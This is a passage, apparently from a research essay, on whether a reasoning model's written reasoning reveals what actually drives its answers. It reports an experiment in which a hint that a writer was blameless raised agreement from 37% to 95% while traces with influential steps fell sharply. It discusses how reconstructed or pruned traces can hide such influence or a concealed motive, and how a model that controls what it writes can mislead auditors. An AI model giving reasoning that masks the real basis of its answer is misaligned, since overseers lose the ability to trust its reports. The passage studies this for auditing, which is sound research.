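*Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports an experiment of this kind, in which a small reasoning model judged 100 personal accounts whose writers, by strong consensus, had behaved badly. Adding a hint that the writer was not in the wrong raised the share of answers agreeing with the hint from 37% to 95%. The share of traces with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer fell from 58% to 15%, which suggests that the hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began.

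A reconstruction of one of those traces could list several plausible reasons for excusing the author, and a reader couldn't tell that the hint had determined the answer. However, the low figure doesn't prove that the model concealed anything, because a trace in which the model openly deferred to the hint could also have no influential steps.

Experiments like this can detect only the influences that someone thinks to test. The trace may suggest others, as when a model writes "Alder is our product, so I should recommend it." Pruning would remove that sentence because it gives the company no reason to choose Alder, so an auditor looking for motives should search the full trace before reading the reconstruction. Finding no such motive there would be weak evidence that the model had none, particularly if the model can control what it writes.
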